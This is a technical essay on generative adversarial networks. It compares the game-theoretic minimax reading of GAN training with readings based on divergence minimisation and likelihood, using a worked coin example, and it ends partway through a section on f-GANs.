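# Generative training as a game: what the GAN minimax framing explains about the loss function and what it hides

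## Generators, discriminators and the two kinds of objective

A generative adversarial network (GAN) learns from a collection of examples, such as photographs of faces, to produce new examples of the same kind. It consists of two neural networks. The generator turns random numbers into samples. The discriminator scores a sample as real or generated, and the generator learns from those scores. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie et al., 2014) introduced the method and described its training as a two-player game.

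Training for most other generative models is explained as a search for the parameters that make the data most probable, rather than as a game. The two explanations rest on objectives that differ first in what a model must be able to compute.

### Maximum likelihood: one number that training lowers

*NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (Goodfellow, 2016) uses "generative model" for any model that learns an estimate of an unknown distribution from a training set drawn from it. Some models represent the estimate explicitly and return a probability for any example, or a density (probability per unit of volume) if the data are continuous. Others can only generate samples from the estimated distribution.

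Training a neural network means adjusting its parameters, the numerical weights inside it. A loss function turns the parameters and some data into a single number, where lower is better, and gradient descent repeatedly adjusts the parameters in the direction that lowers that number. Usually the loss function is fixed, so the same parameters and data give the same loss at any point in training.

For a model with an explicit density there is an obvious candidate. The likelihood is the product of the probabilities that the model assigns to the training examples, and maximum likelihood means choosing the parameters $\theta$ that make this product as large as possible. A product of thousands of small numbers soon rounds to zero on a computer, so practitioners take the logarithm, average, and flip the sign:

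$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log p_\theta(x_i).$$

Language models that predict the next token train by minimising the negative log-likelihood. *How Generative Models Generate* (Chen, 2026) gives the same objective for autoregressive models, which build an observation piece by piece, and for normalising flows, which pass noise through an invertible function. Variational autoencoders approximate it by maximising a lower bound on the log-likelihood.

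Lowering $L$ also brings the model's distribution closer to the data's, in a sense that can be made exact. A divergence is a number that measures how far two distributions differ and is zero when they are equal. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from data to model is the expected log-ratio of their densities, and it splits in two:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{data}}\,\|\,p_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}\!\left[\log\frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_\theta(x)}\right] = -H(p_{\text{data}}) + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}\big[-\log p_\theta(x)\big].$$

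Here $H(p_{\text{data}})$ is the entropy of the data, a measure of how unpredictable they are. It does not contain $\theta$, so it does not depend on the model. The last term is the loss $L$, but averaged over the whole distribution instead of the training set. Both *Notes on Generative Modeling for Feedback Control and Planning* (2026) and *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) use this split to show that minimising KL and maximising expected log-likelihood are the same problem.

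It follows that the floor of the loss is the entropy, not zero. For photographs nobody knows the entropy, so the value of the loss on its own does not show how far the model is from the data. Differences are more informative: if the expected loss falls by 0.1, the KL divergence has fallen by exactly 0.1. (On a finite training set this is only approximately true, since a model can lower its training loss by memorising.)

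### Why many generators have no computable density

A generator is a function $G$ that takes a vector of random noise $z$, usually drawn from a Gaussian distribution, and returns a sample $x = G(z)$. Because $z$ is random, $x$ is random too, and we write its distribution as $p_G$. It is easy to draw samples from $p_G$, but usually hard to compute the density it assigns to a particular photograph.

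If $G$ takes one number and doubles it, the density at $x$ is half the noise density at $x/2$, because $x$ came from $x/2$ and doubling spreads the density over twice the length. Now suppose that $G$ is a neural network that turns 100 noise numbers into the 12,288 numbers of a 64 by 64 pixel colour image. This network has no inverse that would recover the noise from any given image. Its outputs fill only a thin surface in the space of possible images, and most real photographs will not lie on that surface. In *Learning in Implicit Generative Models*, Mohamed and Lakshminarayanan (2016) give the general formula for the density, a high-dimensional derivative of an integral over all the noise vectors that $G$ sends below $x$. They explain that it is useless in practice because nobody can work out which noise vectors those are, the integral often has no known value even when the region is known,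 and the derivative is hard to compute. They call models "implicit" if they specify only a procedure for generating data, and "prescribed" if they specify a log-likelihood.

Without a computable density, we cannot compute $L(\theta)$ or its gradient. Many generators lack such a density, but not all. Goodfellow points out that an invertible network with a computable density can also serve as a GAN generator; the standard training algorithm does not use the density.

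### The discriminator and the value function

What remains available is comparison. One can always draw a batch from the generator, put it beside a batch of real data, and see whether a classifier can separate them. The discriminator $D$ is that classifier. Its output $D(x)$ lies between 0 and 1 and estimates the probability that $x$ came from the data. Goodfellow and colleagues defined a value function that scores the pair of networks together:

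$$V(G,D) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\log D(x)}_{x\text{ drawn from the data}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\log\big(1-D(G(z))\big)}_{z\text{ drawn from the noise}}.$$

The first term is the expected log-probability that $D$ gives to the correct label on a real sample, and the second is the same thing for a generated one. A discriminator that is always right, with full confidence, brings $V$ up to its ceiling of 0. One that outputs 0.5 for everything gets $\log\frac12+\log\frac12=-\log 4$, or about −1.386. (Logarithms here are natural ones, and the unit is the nat.)

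The original training problem is $\min_G\max_D V(G,D)$. For a given generator, the inner maximisation finds the discriminator that makes $V$ as high as possible. The outer minimisation then finds the generator for which that highest value is lowest. Real training only approximates this. Goodfellow and colleagues judged that optimising $D$ to completion at every step would take too much computation and, on a finite dataset, would overfit. They instead alternated between a few gradient steps up $V$ for the discriminator (one step, in their experiments) and one step down for the generator. Procedures of this kind are called gradient descent-ascent. They also proposed replacing the generator's half of the objective with the non-saturating loss $-\log D(G(z))$, because the original gives weak gradients early in training.

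The discriminator's loss is normally $-V$, a positive number, but its scaling varies. Goodfellow's tutorial puts a factor of one half in front of both terms, while the 2014 paper does not. A discriminator loss of 0.693 in one training log and 1.386 in another can therefore describe the same situation.

### The vocabulary of games

In a game, each player's payoff depends on every player's choice. A two-player game is zero-sum if one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. GAN training is zero-sum when the generator's loss is $V$ and the discriminator's is $-V$. The generator's loss in this case is called the minimax loss. A best response is a player's optimal choice when the other player's choice is fixed. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices where neither player can gain by changing only its own.

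A coin is enough to show all of this. The data are heads and tails in equal proportion. The generator has two possible settings, producing heads either 50% or 80% of the time. The discriminator also has two settings. It outputs either 0.5 for both heads and tails, or 0.385 for heads and 0.714 for tails. The last two numbers come from the derivation below. Each cell of the table holds the value of $V$, which is the discriminator's payoff and the generator's loss.

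| | $D$ outputs 0.5 for both | $D$ outputs 0.385 for heads, 0.714 for tails |
|---|---|---|
| $G$ produces heads 50% of the time | −1.386 | −1.515 |
| $G$ produces heads 80% of the time | −1.386 | −1.285 |

Suppose play starts at the bottom left. The discriminator's best response is to move right, which raises $V$ from −1.386 to −1.285. The generator's best response is then to move up, which lowers $V$ to −1.515. The discriminator now does better by moving left, which brings play to the top left. There the discriminator would lower $V$ by moving and the generator would gain nothing, so neither moves. This cell is the Nash equilibrium, where the generator matches the data.

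The two entries in the left column are equal because $V$ is −1.386 whenever the discriminator outputs 0.5 for everything, whatever the generator does. A logged value of −1.386 is therefore as consistent with a useless discriminator as with a perfect generator.

### The optimal discriminator

Restricting the discriminator to two settings was artificial. Suppose instead that it can be any function at all, and hold the generator fixed. Averaging over noise vectors is the same as averaging over the samples they produce, so $V$ becomes one integral:

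$$V(G,D)=\int \Big[\,p_{\text{data}}(x)\log D(x) + p_G(x)\log\big(1-D(x)\big)\Big]\,dx.$$

Since $D$ is free to take any value at any point, its value at one $x$ places no limit on its value at another, and the integral is largest when the bracket is largest at every $x$ separately. Write $a$ for $p_{\text{data}}(x)$, $b$ for $p_G(x)$ and $d$ for $D(x)$. The problem is now to maximise $a\log d + b\log(1-d)$ over a single number $d$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

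$$\frac{a}{d}-\frac{b}{1-d}=0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad a(1-d)=bd \quad\Longrightarrow\quad d=\frac{a}{a+b}.$$

The second derivative, $-a/d^2-b/(1-d)^2$, is negative, so this is a maximum. The best response to a fixed generator is therefore

$$D^*(x)=\frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x)+p_G(x)}.$$

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, interprets $D^*(x)$ as the probability that $x$ is a real sample when a fair coin decides whether to draw a real or a generated one. Rearranging gives $D^*/(1-D^*)=p_{\text{data}}/p_G$, the ratio on which Mohamed and Lakshminarayanan base their account of GANs. Neither density is available, but a classifier can estimate their ratio from samples alone.

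### From the value function to a divergence

The next step is to put $D^*$ back into $V$ and see what is left for the generator to minimise. Substituting gives

$$\max_D V = \int p_{\text{data}}\log\frac{p_{\text{data}}}{p_{\text{data}}+p_G}\,dx+\int p_G\log\frac{p_G}{p_{\text{data}}+p_G}\,dx.$$

Let $m=\frac12(p_{\text{data}}+p_G)$, the equal mixture of the two distributions. Both denominators are then $2m$:

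$$\max_D V = \int p_{\text{data}}\log\frac{p_{\text{data}}}{2m}\,dx+\int p_G\log\frac{p_G}{2m}\,dx.$$

The 2 inside each logarithm comes out as $-\log 2$, and because a density integrates to 1 it contributes exactly $-\log 2$ each time. What remains is a pair of KL divergences:

$$\max_D V = -2\log 2+\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{data}}\,\|\,m)+\mathrm{KL}(p_G\,\|\,m).$$

The average of those two KL terms is the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence between the data and the generator, so

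$$\max_D V = -\log 4 + 2\,\mathrm{JS}(p_{\text{data}}\,\|\,p_G).$$

JS is symmetric, unlike KL, and it is bounded. Neither distribution can exceed twice the mixture at any point, so neither log-ratio can exceed $\log 2$. JS is therefore at most $\log 2\approx 0.693$, which it reaches when the two distributions don't overlap. KL from data to model is unbounded, and it is infinite if the model gives zero probability to something that occurs in the data.

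If some available generator reproduces the data distribution exactly (the realisable setting), the lowest possible value of $\max_D V$ is $-\log 4$. This value is reached only when $p_G=p_{\text{data}}$, where $D^*$ equals 0.5 everywhere. Goodfellow and colleagues proved this in 2014 for an unrestricted discriminator and full distributions. *From Approximation to Emergence* cautions that the result does not establish that alternating training is stable, or that the discriminator's gradients are useful everywhere. Other choices of $V$ lead to other divergences, and a constrained version leads to the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability mass has to travel.

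### The coin in numbers

Go back to the generator that produces heads 80% of the time, with data at 50%. The optimal discriminator outputs $0.5/(0.5+0.8)=0.385$ for heads and $0.5/(0.5+0.2)=0.714$ for tails, which is where the table's second column came from. Heads are over-produced, so heads look suspicious. The value function is then

$$V = 0.5\log 0.385+0.5\log 0.714+0.8\log 0.615+0.2\log 0.286=-1.285.$$

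Subtracting $-\log 4$ leaves 0.101, and half of that is the JS divergence, 0.051 nats. Calculating the divergence directly gives the same result. The mixture is (0.65, 0.35), and the two KL divergences to it are 0.0472 and 0.0542, which average 0.0507.

In this toy case we know the generator's density, so we can also compute its likelihood. The expected negative log-likelihood is $-0.5\log 0.8-0.5\log 0.2=0.916$ nats. The entropy of a fair coin accounts for 0.693 nats of that, and the remaining 0.223 nats are the KL divergence from data to model.

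| Quantity | Generator at (0.8, 0.2) | Generator at (0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal $D$ for heads, tails | 0.385, 0.714 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| $V$ at the optimal $D$ | −1.285 | −1.386 |
| JS divergence | 0.051 | 0 |
| Expected negative log-likelihood | 0.916 | 0.693 |
| KL from data to model | 0.223 | 0 |

The KL divergence from data to model and the JS divergence are both zero at the same generator, but they can penalize the same error very differently. If the data are fair coin flips and the generator never produces tails, KL is infinite, while JS is only 0.216 nats, less than a third of its maximum.

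### Game, divergence or likelihood

This algebra is not in dispute, but explanations of GANs differ in which part of it they put first. *Image Modeling* (2026), a survey, starts with the game, describing a zero-sum contest whose goal is an equilibrium rather than a maximised likelihood. *The Minimax Principle II*, a chapter from a Princeton course on deep learning theory, likewise contrasts GANs with diffusion and language models, which train on a "well-defined, static objective". Goodfellow prefers the word "game" because each network's cost depends on parameters that only the other network's updates can change, so the solution is a Nash equilibrium rather than a minimum.

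Chen (2026) writes in *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* that, with an optimal discriminator, the generator is reducing the Jensen-Shannon divergence and "not maximising likelihood". But Goodfellow's tutorial includes a different generator loss that, also with an optimal discriminator, makes GAN training equivalent in expectation to minimising the KL divergence from data to model, and therefore to maximising likelihood.

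Someone who finds −1.285 in a training log could read it as the current score in a game, as a distance of 0.051 with a constant attached, or as a poor substitute for the 0.223 that a likelihood would have measured. The question is which of these best describes what training optimises.

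## The first view: training is a game that seeks an equilibrium

GAN training is called a game because each network's loss depends on both networks' parameters, but each network controls only its own. The discriminator has parameters $\theta_D$ and loss $J_D(\theta_D,\theta_G)$, and the generator has parameters $\theta_G$ and loss $J_G(\theta_D,\theta_G)$. For Goodfellow, the solution is a local Nash equilibrium, a pair $(\theta_D,\theta_G)$ at which $J_D$ is at a local minimum with respect to $\theta_D$ alone, and $J_G$ with respect to $\theta_G$ alone.

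### Losses that do not fall

On a fixed loss, a small enough step downhill is progress, and the next step builds on it. In a game, one player's step also changes the other player's loss. When the discriminator in the coin table moved to its best response, the generator's minimax loss rose from −1.386 to −1.285, even though the generator had not changed.

So a rising generator loss is not evidence that the generator is getting worse, nor is a flat one evidence that training has stopped, although someone used to maximum likelihood would draw both conclusions.

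Goodfellow called non-convergence the largest problem facing GANs. An update that lowers one player's loss can raise the other's, and sometimes the two "repeatedly undo each others' progress". Small gradient steps can even circle an equilibrium without approaching it. In practice, he reported, GANs often drift from generating one kind of sample to another without settling.

### A frozen discriminator

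Against the discriminator's 0.385 and 0.714, the generator's best response in the table was 50% heads, but only because the table gave it two settings. Let the generator choose any probability $q$ of heads. The part of $V$ that depends on $q$ is

$$q\log 0.615+(1-q)\log 0.286=-1.253+0.767\,q.$$

This is a straight line, lowest at $q=0$. The best response to the frozen discriminator is therefore to produce tails every time. The generator's loss drops from −1.285 to −1.899, while the JS divergence from the data rises from 0.051 to 0.216.

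The same thing happens with images. Barnett (2018), in *Convergence Problems with Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)*, proved that for any continuous discriminator on a closed and bounded data space, the best generator maps every noise vector to a point where the discriminator's output is highest. Earlier papers had stated this without proof. This is an extreme form of mode collapse, and it results from fully optimizing the generator while the discriminator stays fixed.

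Suppose the players take turns and always play a full best response. If the generator produces only tails, the optimal discriminator outputs 1 for heads and 0.333 for tails. The generator's best response is to produce only heads. The discriminator then swaps its two outputs, and the generator returns to tails. This cycle repeats forever, and the JS divergence stays at 0.216. Goodfellow reproduces an experiment by Metz and colleagues (2016) with much the same behavior. The target was a ring of separate clusters in the plane. The generator produced one cluster at a time and moved to another whenever the discriminator had learned to reject the current one.

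Real training takes small steps instead of full best responses, and this makes a large difference. A step from 80% heads to 79% lowers both the generator's loss and the divergence. Problems arise when the generator moves too far along the line before the discriminator catches up. Goodfellow and colleagues warned in 2014 against training the generator too much without updating the discriminator, because the generator may send too many noise vectors to the same output.

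### Min-max and max-min

In the original problem, $\min_G\max_D V$, the generator commits first and the discriminator responds. With the discriminator's best response, $V$ is −0.955 for a generator that produces all tails, −1.285 for one that produces 80% heads and −1.386 for one that produces 50% heads.

Reversing the order gives $\max_D\min_G V$, where the discriminator commits first and the generator responds as it did to the frozen discriminator. A discriminator that outputs 0.385 and 0.714 for the two outcomes gets −1.899. Outputting 0.5 for both is better, because it guarantees −1.386 whatever the generator does.

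Both orders give the value −1.386. Mohebbi Moghadam, Boroomand and colleagues (2021), in *Games of GANs*, connect this agreement to von Neumann's theorem that in any finite two-player zero-sum game where players can randomise over their choices, the min-max and max-min values both equal the value at a Nash equilibrium. The coin game is not finite, because the discriminator can output any number between 0 and 1, but $V$ is simple enough here that the two values still agree. For neural networks, the two values are not guaranteed to agree, and an equilibrium may not exist.

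The min-max and max-min orders can have the same value but different optimal generators. In the min-max order, only the 50% generator achieves −1.386. In the max-min order, the discriminator is fixed first, at 0.5 everywhere, and every generator then achieves −1.386, including the one that produces only tails.

Goodfellow offers this as a possible cause of mode collapse. Simultaneous gradient steps follow neither order. Practitioners hope that the steps will behave like min-max, and in his experience they often behave like max-min. He gives two reasons to blame the order of play and not the choice of divergence:

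- Generators still collapse when their loss approximates the KL divergence from data to model, which penalises missing kinds of sample without limit.
- They often collapse to fewer kinds of sample than the divergence would favour, given what the network could represent.

Metz and colleagues computed the generator's gradient through several anticipated discriminator steps, which moves training closer to the min-max order. Fully maximising over the discriminator takes tens of thousands of steps, but ten or fewer were enough to noticeably reduce mode dropping. This is decent evidence that the order matters, though as of Goodfellow's tutorial nobody had scaled the method up to ImageNet, a large and varied image collection.

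### The equilibrium exerts no pull

At the coin's equilibrium, the discriminator outputs 0.5 for everything, so the generator's loss is the same whatever it produces. The gradient of that loss is therefore zero at every generator setting, and the generator could move away from the equilibrium without increasing its loss.

The generator stays near 50% heads because the discriminator reacts when it moves away. If the generator drifts to 60% heads, the discriminator's best response becomes 0.455 for heads and 0.556 for tails. The generator's loss then has a slope of 0.205 in the probability of heads, so gradient descent moves the generator back toward 50%. If the discriminator outputs 0.5 for both, the slope is zero and there is no correction.

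The game view is limited because an equilibrium is only a point where training could settle. Whether training gets there depends on how the discriminator behaves everywhere else, which the definition of an equilibrium doesn't cover.

### The non-saturating loss

Most GAN implementations use the non-saturating loss instead of the minimax loss, for the sake of its stronger gradients early in training. To see where these come from, write the discriminator's output as $D=1/(1+e^{-a})$, where $a$ is the unbounded score that the network computes before converting it to a probability. Then

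$$\frac{d}{da}\log(1-D)=-D,\qquad \frac{d}{da}\big(-\log D\big)=-(1-D).$$

For a sample that the discriminator rates at 0.01, the gradient with respect to the score has size 0.01 under the minimax loss and 0.99 under the non-saturating loss. The minimax gradient is therefore smallest for the generator's least convincing samples. To measure this effect in an image GAN, Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, froze the generator and trained a new discriminator from scratch. Within 4,000 discriminator steps, the generator's minimax gradient had shrunk by five orders of magnitude, in what they describe as the best case.

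*Inception Score, Label Smoothing, Gradient Vanishing and -log(D(x)) Alternative* (2017) points out that, for any single sample, the two losses push in the same direction and differ only in strength. But a generator update averages over many samples, and the non-saturating loss gives far more weight to those the discriminator rejects, so the averaged updates can point in different directions.

The following table runs the coin through one round of training with the non-saturating loss. The discriminator's loss is $-V$ throughout.

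| Step | Generator's loss | Discriminator's loss | JS divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start: 80% heads, $D$ outputs 0.5 | 0.693 | 1.386 | 0.051 |
| $D$ moves to its best response | 0.832 | 1.285 | 0.051 |
| $G$ moves to 50% heads | 0.646 | 1.515 | 0 |
| $D$ moves to its best response | 0.693 | 1.386 | 0 |

When the generator moves, its loss falls by 0.186 and the discriminator's rises by 0.230. In a zero-sum game the two changes would be equal in size. Goodfellow notes that this version of the game therefore has no single value function, and that its motivation is purely heuristic, to give each player a strong gradient when it is losing. The familiar formula $\min_G\max_D V$ now describes only the discriminator's objective.

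The first and last rows would look identical in a training log, although the generator has gone from clearly wrong to exactly right.

### Training where the divergence gives no direction

If GAN training were gradient descent on the JS divergence, it should fail wherever that divergence has no useful gradient. *Many Paths to Equilibrium* (Fedus, Rosca, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2017) tested this in a setup that earlier theoretical work had used as a thought experiment, where the data lie on one line and the generator's samples on a parallel one. The lines never overlap, so the JS divergence is $\log 2$ however close they are, and its gradient gives no direction for moving the generator's line closer to the data.

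Fedus and colleagues tested GAN variants on data that followed a Gaussian distribution along a randomly placed line in a high-dimensional space. The generator had the same form, with a direction and an offset to learn, and the discriminator was a network with one hidden layer. They trained each variant for 200,000 generator steps, with five discriminator updates per step. Because the real and generated distributions were both Gaussian, they could measure the distance between them exactly. They averaged the results over 1,000 runs per setting.

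The non-saturating GAN moved onto the data line. It also learned the distribution when the generator had more random inputs than the task needed, although it suffered mode collapse from a poor starting point. But in higher dimensions, at a fixed learning rate, it fit the data worse than the other variants did. It also did worse with 100 discriminator updates per generator step than with 1, 5 or 10.

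That last result, in which more discriminator training made the fit worse, is hard to explain with a simple divergence view. More training should bring the discriminator closer to optimal and the generator's gradient closer to the divergence's. Arjovsky and Bottou's explanation was that when the two distributions do not overlap, a nearly optimal discriminator outputs almost 0 on generated samples. The non-saturating gradient divides by that output, so small errors in the discriminator become very large errors in the update. Under a simplified noise model, they proved that the updates have infinite variance and no average direction. They conceded that the model's assumption of independent errors was too strong, but in their image GAN the gradients did grow larger and noisier as the discriminator improved, and the resulting updates made the samples worse.

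Fedus and colleagues also separated a popular fix from the theory behind it. A gradient penalty adds a term to the discriminator's loss,

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\lVert\nabla D(\hat x)\rVert-1)^2\big],$$

which keeps the steepness of the discriminator close to 1 at chosen points $\hat x$. One such penalty came from a GAN built to minimise the Wasserstein distance, where the theory says that an optimal critic has this property. It applies at points between real and generated samples. Another, called DRAGAN, came from a game-theoretic argument about the minimax loss, and applies near the real data. Fedus and colleagues attached both penalties to the non-saturating GAN, for which neither argument holds.

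Both penalties stabilised training and improved convergence on the line task. On three image datasets (coloured digits, celebrity faces and the small photographs of CIFAR-10), they made the non-saturating GAN less sensitive to its settings across 27 combinations of learning rates and input sizes, and tended to improve its best results. Mode collapse became rarer but did not disappear. The penalised non-saturating GANs performed about as well as the penalised Wasserstein GAN while using one discriminator update per step instead of five, though the Wasserstein GAN did better by one measure on two of the three datasets.

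This makes it unlikely that the penalty helps only by making estimates of the Wasserstein distance more accurate. A smoother discriminator seems to be useful in itself. Some divergence could still be falling, though, since a penalised discriminator might be estimating one other than the Wasserstein distance.

### The reply: a different divergence

Fedus and colleagues compared the non-saturating GAN with JS minimisation. But the JS result holds for the minimax loss, and changing the generator's loss may change the divergence. Arjovsky and Bottou had already worked out which quantity the non-saturating loss lowers when the discriminator is optimal. Since $D^*/(1-D^*)=p_{\text{data}}/p_G$,

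$$-\log D^*(x)=\log\frac{p_G(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x)}-\log\big(1-D^*(x)\big).$$

Average over the generator's samples and take the gradient with $D^*$ frozen. The first part gives the gradient of $\mathrm{KL}(p_G\,\|\,p_{\text{data}})$, often called the reverse KL because it runs from model to data. The second part is the minimax loss with its sign flipped, so it gives the gradient of $-2\,\mathrm{JS}$. The non-saturating gradient is therefore the gradient of

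$$\mathrm{KL}(p_G\,\|\,p_{\text{data}})-2\,\mathrm{JS}(p_{\text{data}}\,\|\,p_G).$$

The reverse KL penalizes a generator heavily for samples that look unlike the data and only lightly for omitting kinds of data. Arjovsky and Bottou thought this explained why GANs make good-looking samples but drop modes. The minus sign bothered them because it seemed to push the two distributions apart.

Shannon, Battenberg and colleagues (2020), in *Non-saturating GAN training as divergence minimization*, showed that the sign is harmless. With $m$ again the equal mixture of data and generator, the terms combine:

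$$\mathrm{KL}(p_G\,\|\,p_{\text{data}})-\mathrm{KL}(p_G\,\|\,m)-\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{data}}\,\|\,m)=\int(p_G+p_{\text{data}})\log\frac{m}{p_{\text{data}}}\,dx=2\,\mathrm{KL}(m\,\|\,p_{\text{data}}).$$

The result is itself a divergence, and it is zero only when the generator matches the data. Shannon and colleagues call it the softened reverse KL. For the coin at 80% heads, the reverse KL is 0.193 and twice the JS divergence is 0.101. The difference is 0.091, and computing $2\,\mathrm{KL}(m\,\|\,p_{\text{data}})$ directly gives the same value.

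Shannon and colleagues also corrected the 2014 paper's claim that the minimax and non-saturating losses lead to the same fixed point. The claim is true if the generator can match the data exactly, because every divergence is then zero. Otherwise, the two losses can lead to different points. They tested this by fitting a single Gaussian to a mixture of two, which it cannot match exactly, using five discriminator updates per generator step. The minimax loss settled near the minimum of the JS divergence, and the non-saturating loss near the minimum of the softened reverse KL. We can predict these endpoints from the divergences, but not from the idea of an equilibrium alone.

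The same algebra explains the uninformative log. When the discriminator is optimal, $m/p_{\text{data}}=1/(2D^*)$, so the softened reverse KL equals

$$-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}\log D^*(x)-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_G}\log D^*(x)-\log 4.$$

The usual generator loss is only the middle term of the formula. Shannon and colleagues advise plotting the softened reverse KL instead, because the generator's loss may not fall even when training is going well. For the coin after the discriminator's first move, the formula gives $0.646+0.832-1.386$, which matches the correct value of 0.091 up to rounding. The plot still depends on a good discriminator. At the start, when the discriminator outputs 0.5 for everything, the formula wrongly gives zero.

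Shannon and colleagues explain only part of the case made by Fedus and colleagues, who had also shown that for two widely separated Gaussians the non-saturating loss has a strong gradient where the JS divergence has almost none. Shannon and colleagues fully account for this result by showing that the strong gradient belongs to the softened reverse KL. Their derivation does not cover the parallel lines, because it needs both densities to be positive everywhere. On parallel lines the softened reverse KL is infinite at every distance, so it has no more of a useful gradient than JS does. An account that assumes an optimal discriminator therefore cannot explain why the GAN still learned, presumably because its imperfect discriminator sloped smoothly from one line to the other.

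### Is the generator's loss a divergence at all?

Jolicoeur-Martineau (2018), in *GANs beyond divergence minimization*, raises a more basic objection to the divergence reading. A divergence reaches its minimum of zero when the distributions match, and an optimal discriminator then outputs 0.5. But the usual generator losses are lowest when the discriminator outputs 1 on generated samples, so the generator's updates push the output past 0.5. In the coin example, moving to all tails against a frozen discriminator lowered $V$ to −1.899. Converting that value to a JS divergence with the formula for an optimal discriminator gives −0.256, which is impossible because a divergence cannot be negative.

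The two positions are less opposed than they look. With the discriminator frozen, the coin generator's minimax loss is a straight line in the probability of heads. With a discriminator that is always optimal, the loss is a curve, $-\log 4$ plus twice the JS divergence. The line touches the curve at the generator's current setting, 80%, and has the same slope there. Arjovsky and Bottou, and Shannon and colleagues, are right about the slope, and therefore about the effect of a small step. Jolicoeur-Martineau is right that the line is not the curve and has its minimum somewhere else. In practice, they disagree about step sizes and how often the discriminator catches up. Jolicoeur-Martineau considers a similar compromise, in which the generator repeatedly overshoots and the divergence is re-estimated, but limits it to GANs that train the discriminator for many steps between generator updates.

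The experiments in the same paper test whether it helps to give the generator a loss that is a true divergence when the discriminator is optimal. One family of such losses pulls the discriminator's output on generated samples towards the midpoint instead of towards 1. On a two-dimensional spiral, several of these failed badly, with errors around 1.5, compared with 0.052 for the minimax loss. On CIFAR-10, with the standard discriminator, the non-saturating loss reached an FID (an image quality score where lower is better) of 57.7, and the minimax loss reached 90.5. Of 30 alternative generator losses, some of them divergences and some not, 29 landed between 56.0 and 66.7, and one failed completely. Each CIFAR-10 figure comes from a single run of 25 epochs (passes through the data), too short to reach the best achievable quality, so gaps of a few points mean little. But losses with quite different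 minima trained about equally well, which is evidence against the idea that the generator learns because its own loss is a divergence.

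## The second view: the discriminator computes a loss for the generator

On the divergence reading, GAN training minimises $\max_D V(G,D)$, which depends only on the generator, and we train the discriminator to evaluate that maximum. The "opponent" is then part of the loss function, unusual only because it must itself be trained. A defender of this reading can accept that the generator's loss is not a divergence while the discriminator is frozen.

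*The Numerics of GANs* (Mescheder, Nowozin and Geiger, 2017) describes GANs as "best understood in the context of divergence minimization", although most of the paper studies gradient methods for two-player games. Goodfellow preferred the word "game" but also offered a cooperative reading, in which the discriminator estimates the ratio of two densities and the generator learns from that estimate. In this reading the discriminator is "more like a teacher" than an adversary. He added that the reading had not yet changed the mathematics.

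Isola's lecture slides *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) give a practical motivation for this view. Researchers had designed one loss by hand for colouring black-and-white photographs and another for sharpening low-resolution ones. A discriminator, D, that learns to separate real images from generated ones might replace both, so from the generator's side "D is a loss function".

Some objectives don't need a second network. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is the largest gap between a function's average output on real samples and its average on generated ones, where the function comes from a family built on a similarity measure. The best function in that family has a formula, so the maximisation is a plain calculation and a generator can train on MMD by ordinary gradient descent. *Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) reports that the method has seen limited use, partly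 because the amount of computation grows with the square of the batch size and the method seems to need large batches (1,000 samples in the original experiments, against the usual 32 or 64).

### Why the generator can use a frozen discriminator

Training the generator requires the gradient of $\max_D V$, not just its value. The optimal discriminator changes with the generator, but the envelope theorem (Danskin's theorem is one version) lets us compute this gradient without differentiating through the discriminator's training run.

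Write $\theta$ for the generator's parameters and $F(\theta)=V(\theta,D^*(\theta))$ for the value at the optimal discriminator. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{dF}{d\theta}=\frac{\partial V}{\partial \theta}+\frac{\partial V}{\partial D}\cdot\frac{dD^*}{d\theta}.$$

The second term is the effect of the discriminator's response to a change in the generator. This term is zero because $D^*$ maximises $V$, so $\partial V/\partial D$ is zero at $D^*$. The total gradient therefore equals the gradient with the discriminator held fixed.

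The coin lets us check this at $q=0.8$. With the discriminator frozen at its best response (0.385 for heads, 0.714 for tails), $V$ is the straight line found earlier, whose slope is $\log 0.615-\log 0.286=0.767$. For the other route, substitute the optimal discriminator first and differentiate $-\log 4+2\,\mathrm{JS}$ as a function of $q$. Most of the terms cancel, which leaves

$$\log\frac{q}{q+0.5}-\log\frac{1-q}{1.5-q},$$

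and at $q=0.8$ this is also 0.767. The cancellation is easy to see in numbers. Raising $D$ slightly at heads increases the real-data term of $V$ at a rate of $0.5/0.385=1.3$ and decreases the generated term at a rate of $0.8/0.615=1.3$. At tails both rates are 0.7. The discriminator's response therefore adds nothing.

Goodfellow and colleagues used this step in 2014 to prove that training converges when the discriminator is optimal at every step and the generator's distribution changes by small amounts. They noted that the proof does not cover networks, where training changes parameters rather than the distribution directly.

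Having an optimal discriminator matters more for the gradient than for the value. Suppose the discriminator is only partly trained and outputs 0.45 for heads and 0.6 for tails. Then $V$ is −1.316, which is 69% of the way from −1.386 (a useless discriminator) to −1.285 (the optimal one). But the slope is $\log 0.55-\log 0.4=0.318$, only about two fifths of the correct 0.767. In general, a small error $\varepsilon$ in the discriminator changes $V$ by an amount of order $\varepsilon^2$ but the generator's gradient by an amount of order $\varepsilon$. So a discriminator whose own loss has almost stopped improving may still give the generator a poor gradient.

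### Turning a divergence into a maximisation

If the discriminator is a device for computing a divergence, it should be possible to start from a divergence and work out which discriminator computes it. Nowozin, Cseke and Tomioka (2016), in *f-GAN*, do this for a large family. An f-divergence has the form

$$D_f(p_{\text{data}}\,\|\,p_G)=\int p_G(x)\,f\!\left(\frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_G(x)}\right)dx,$$

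where $f$ is a convex function with $f(1)=0$. Choosing $f(u)=u\log u$ gives the KL divergence from data to model, and $f(u)=-\log u$ gives the reverse KL. The JS divergence also belongs to the family.

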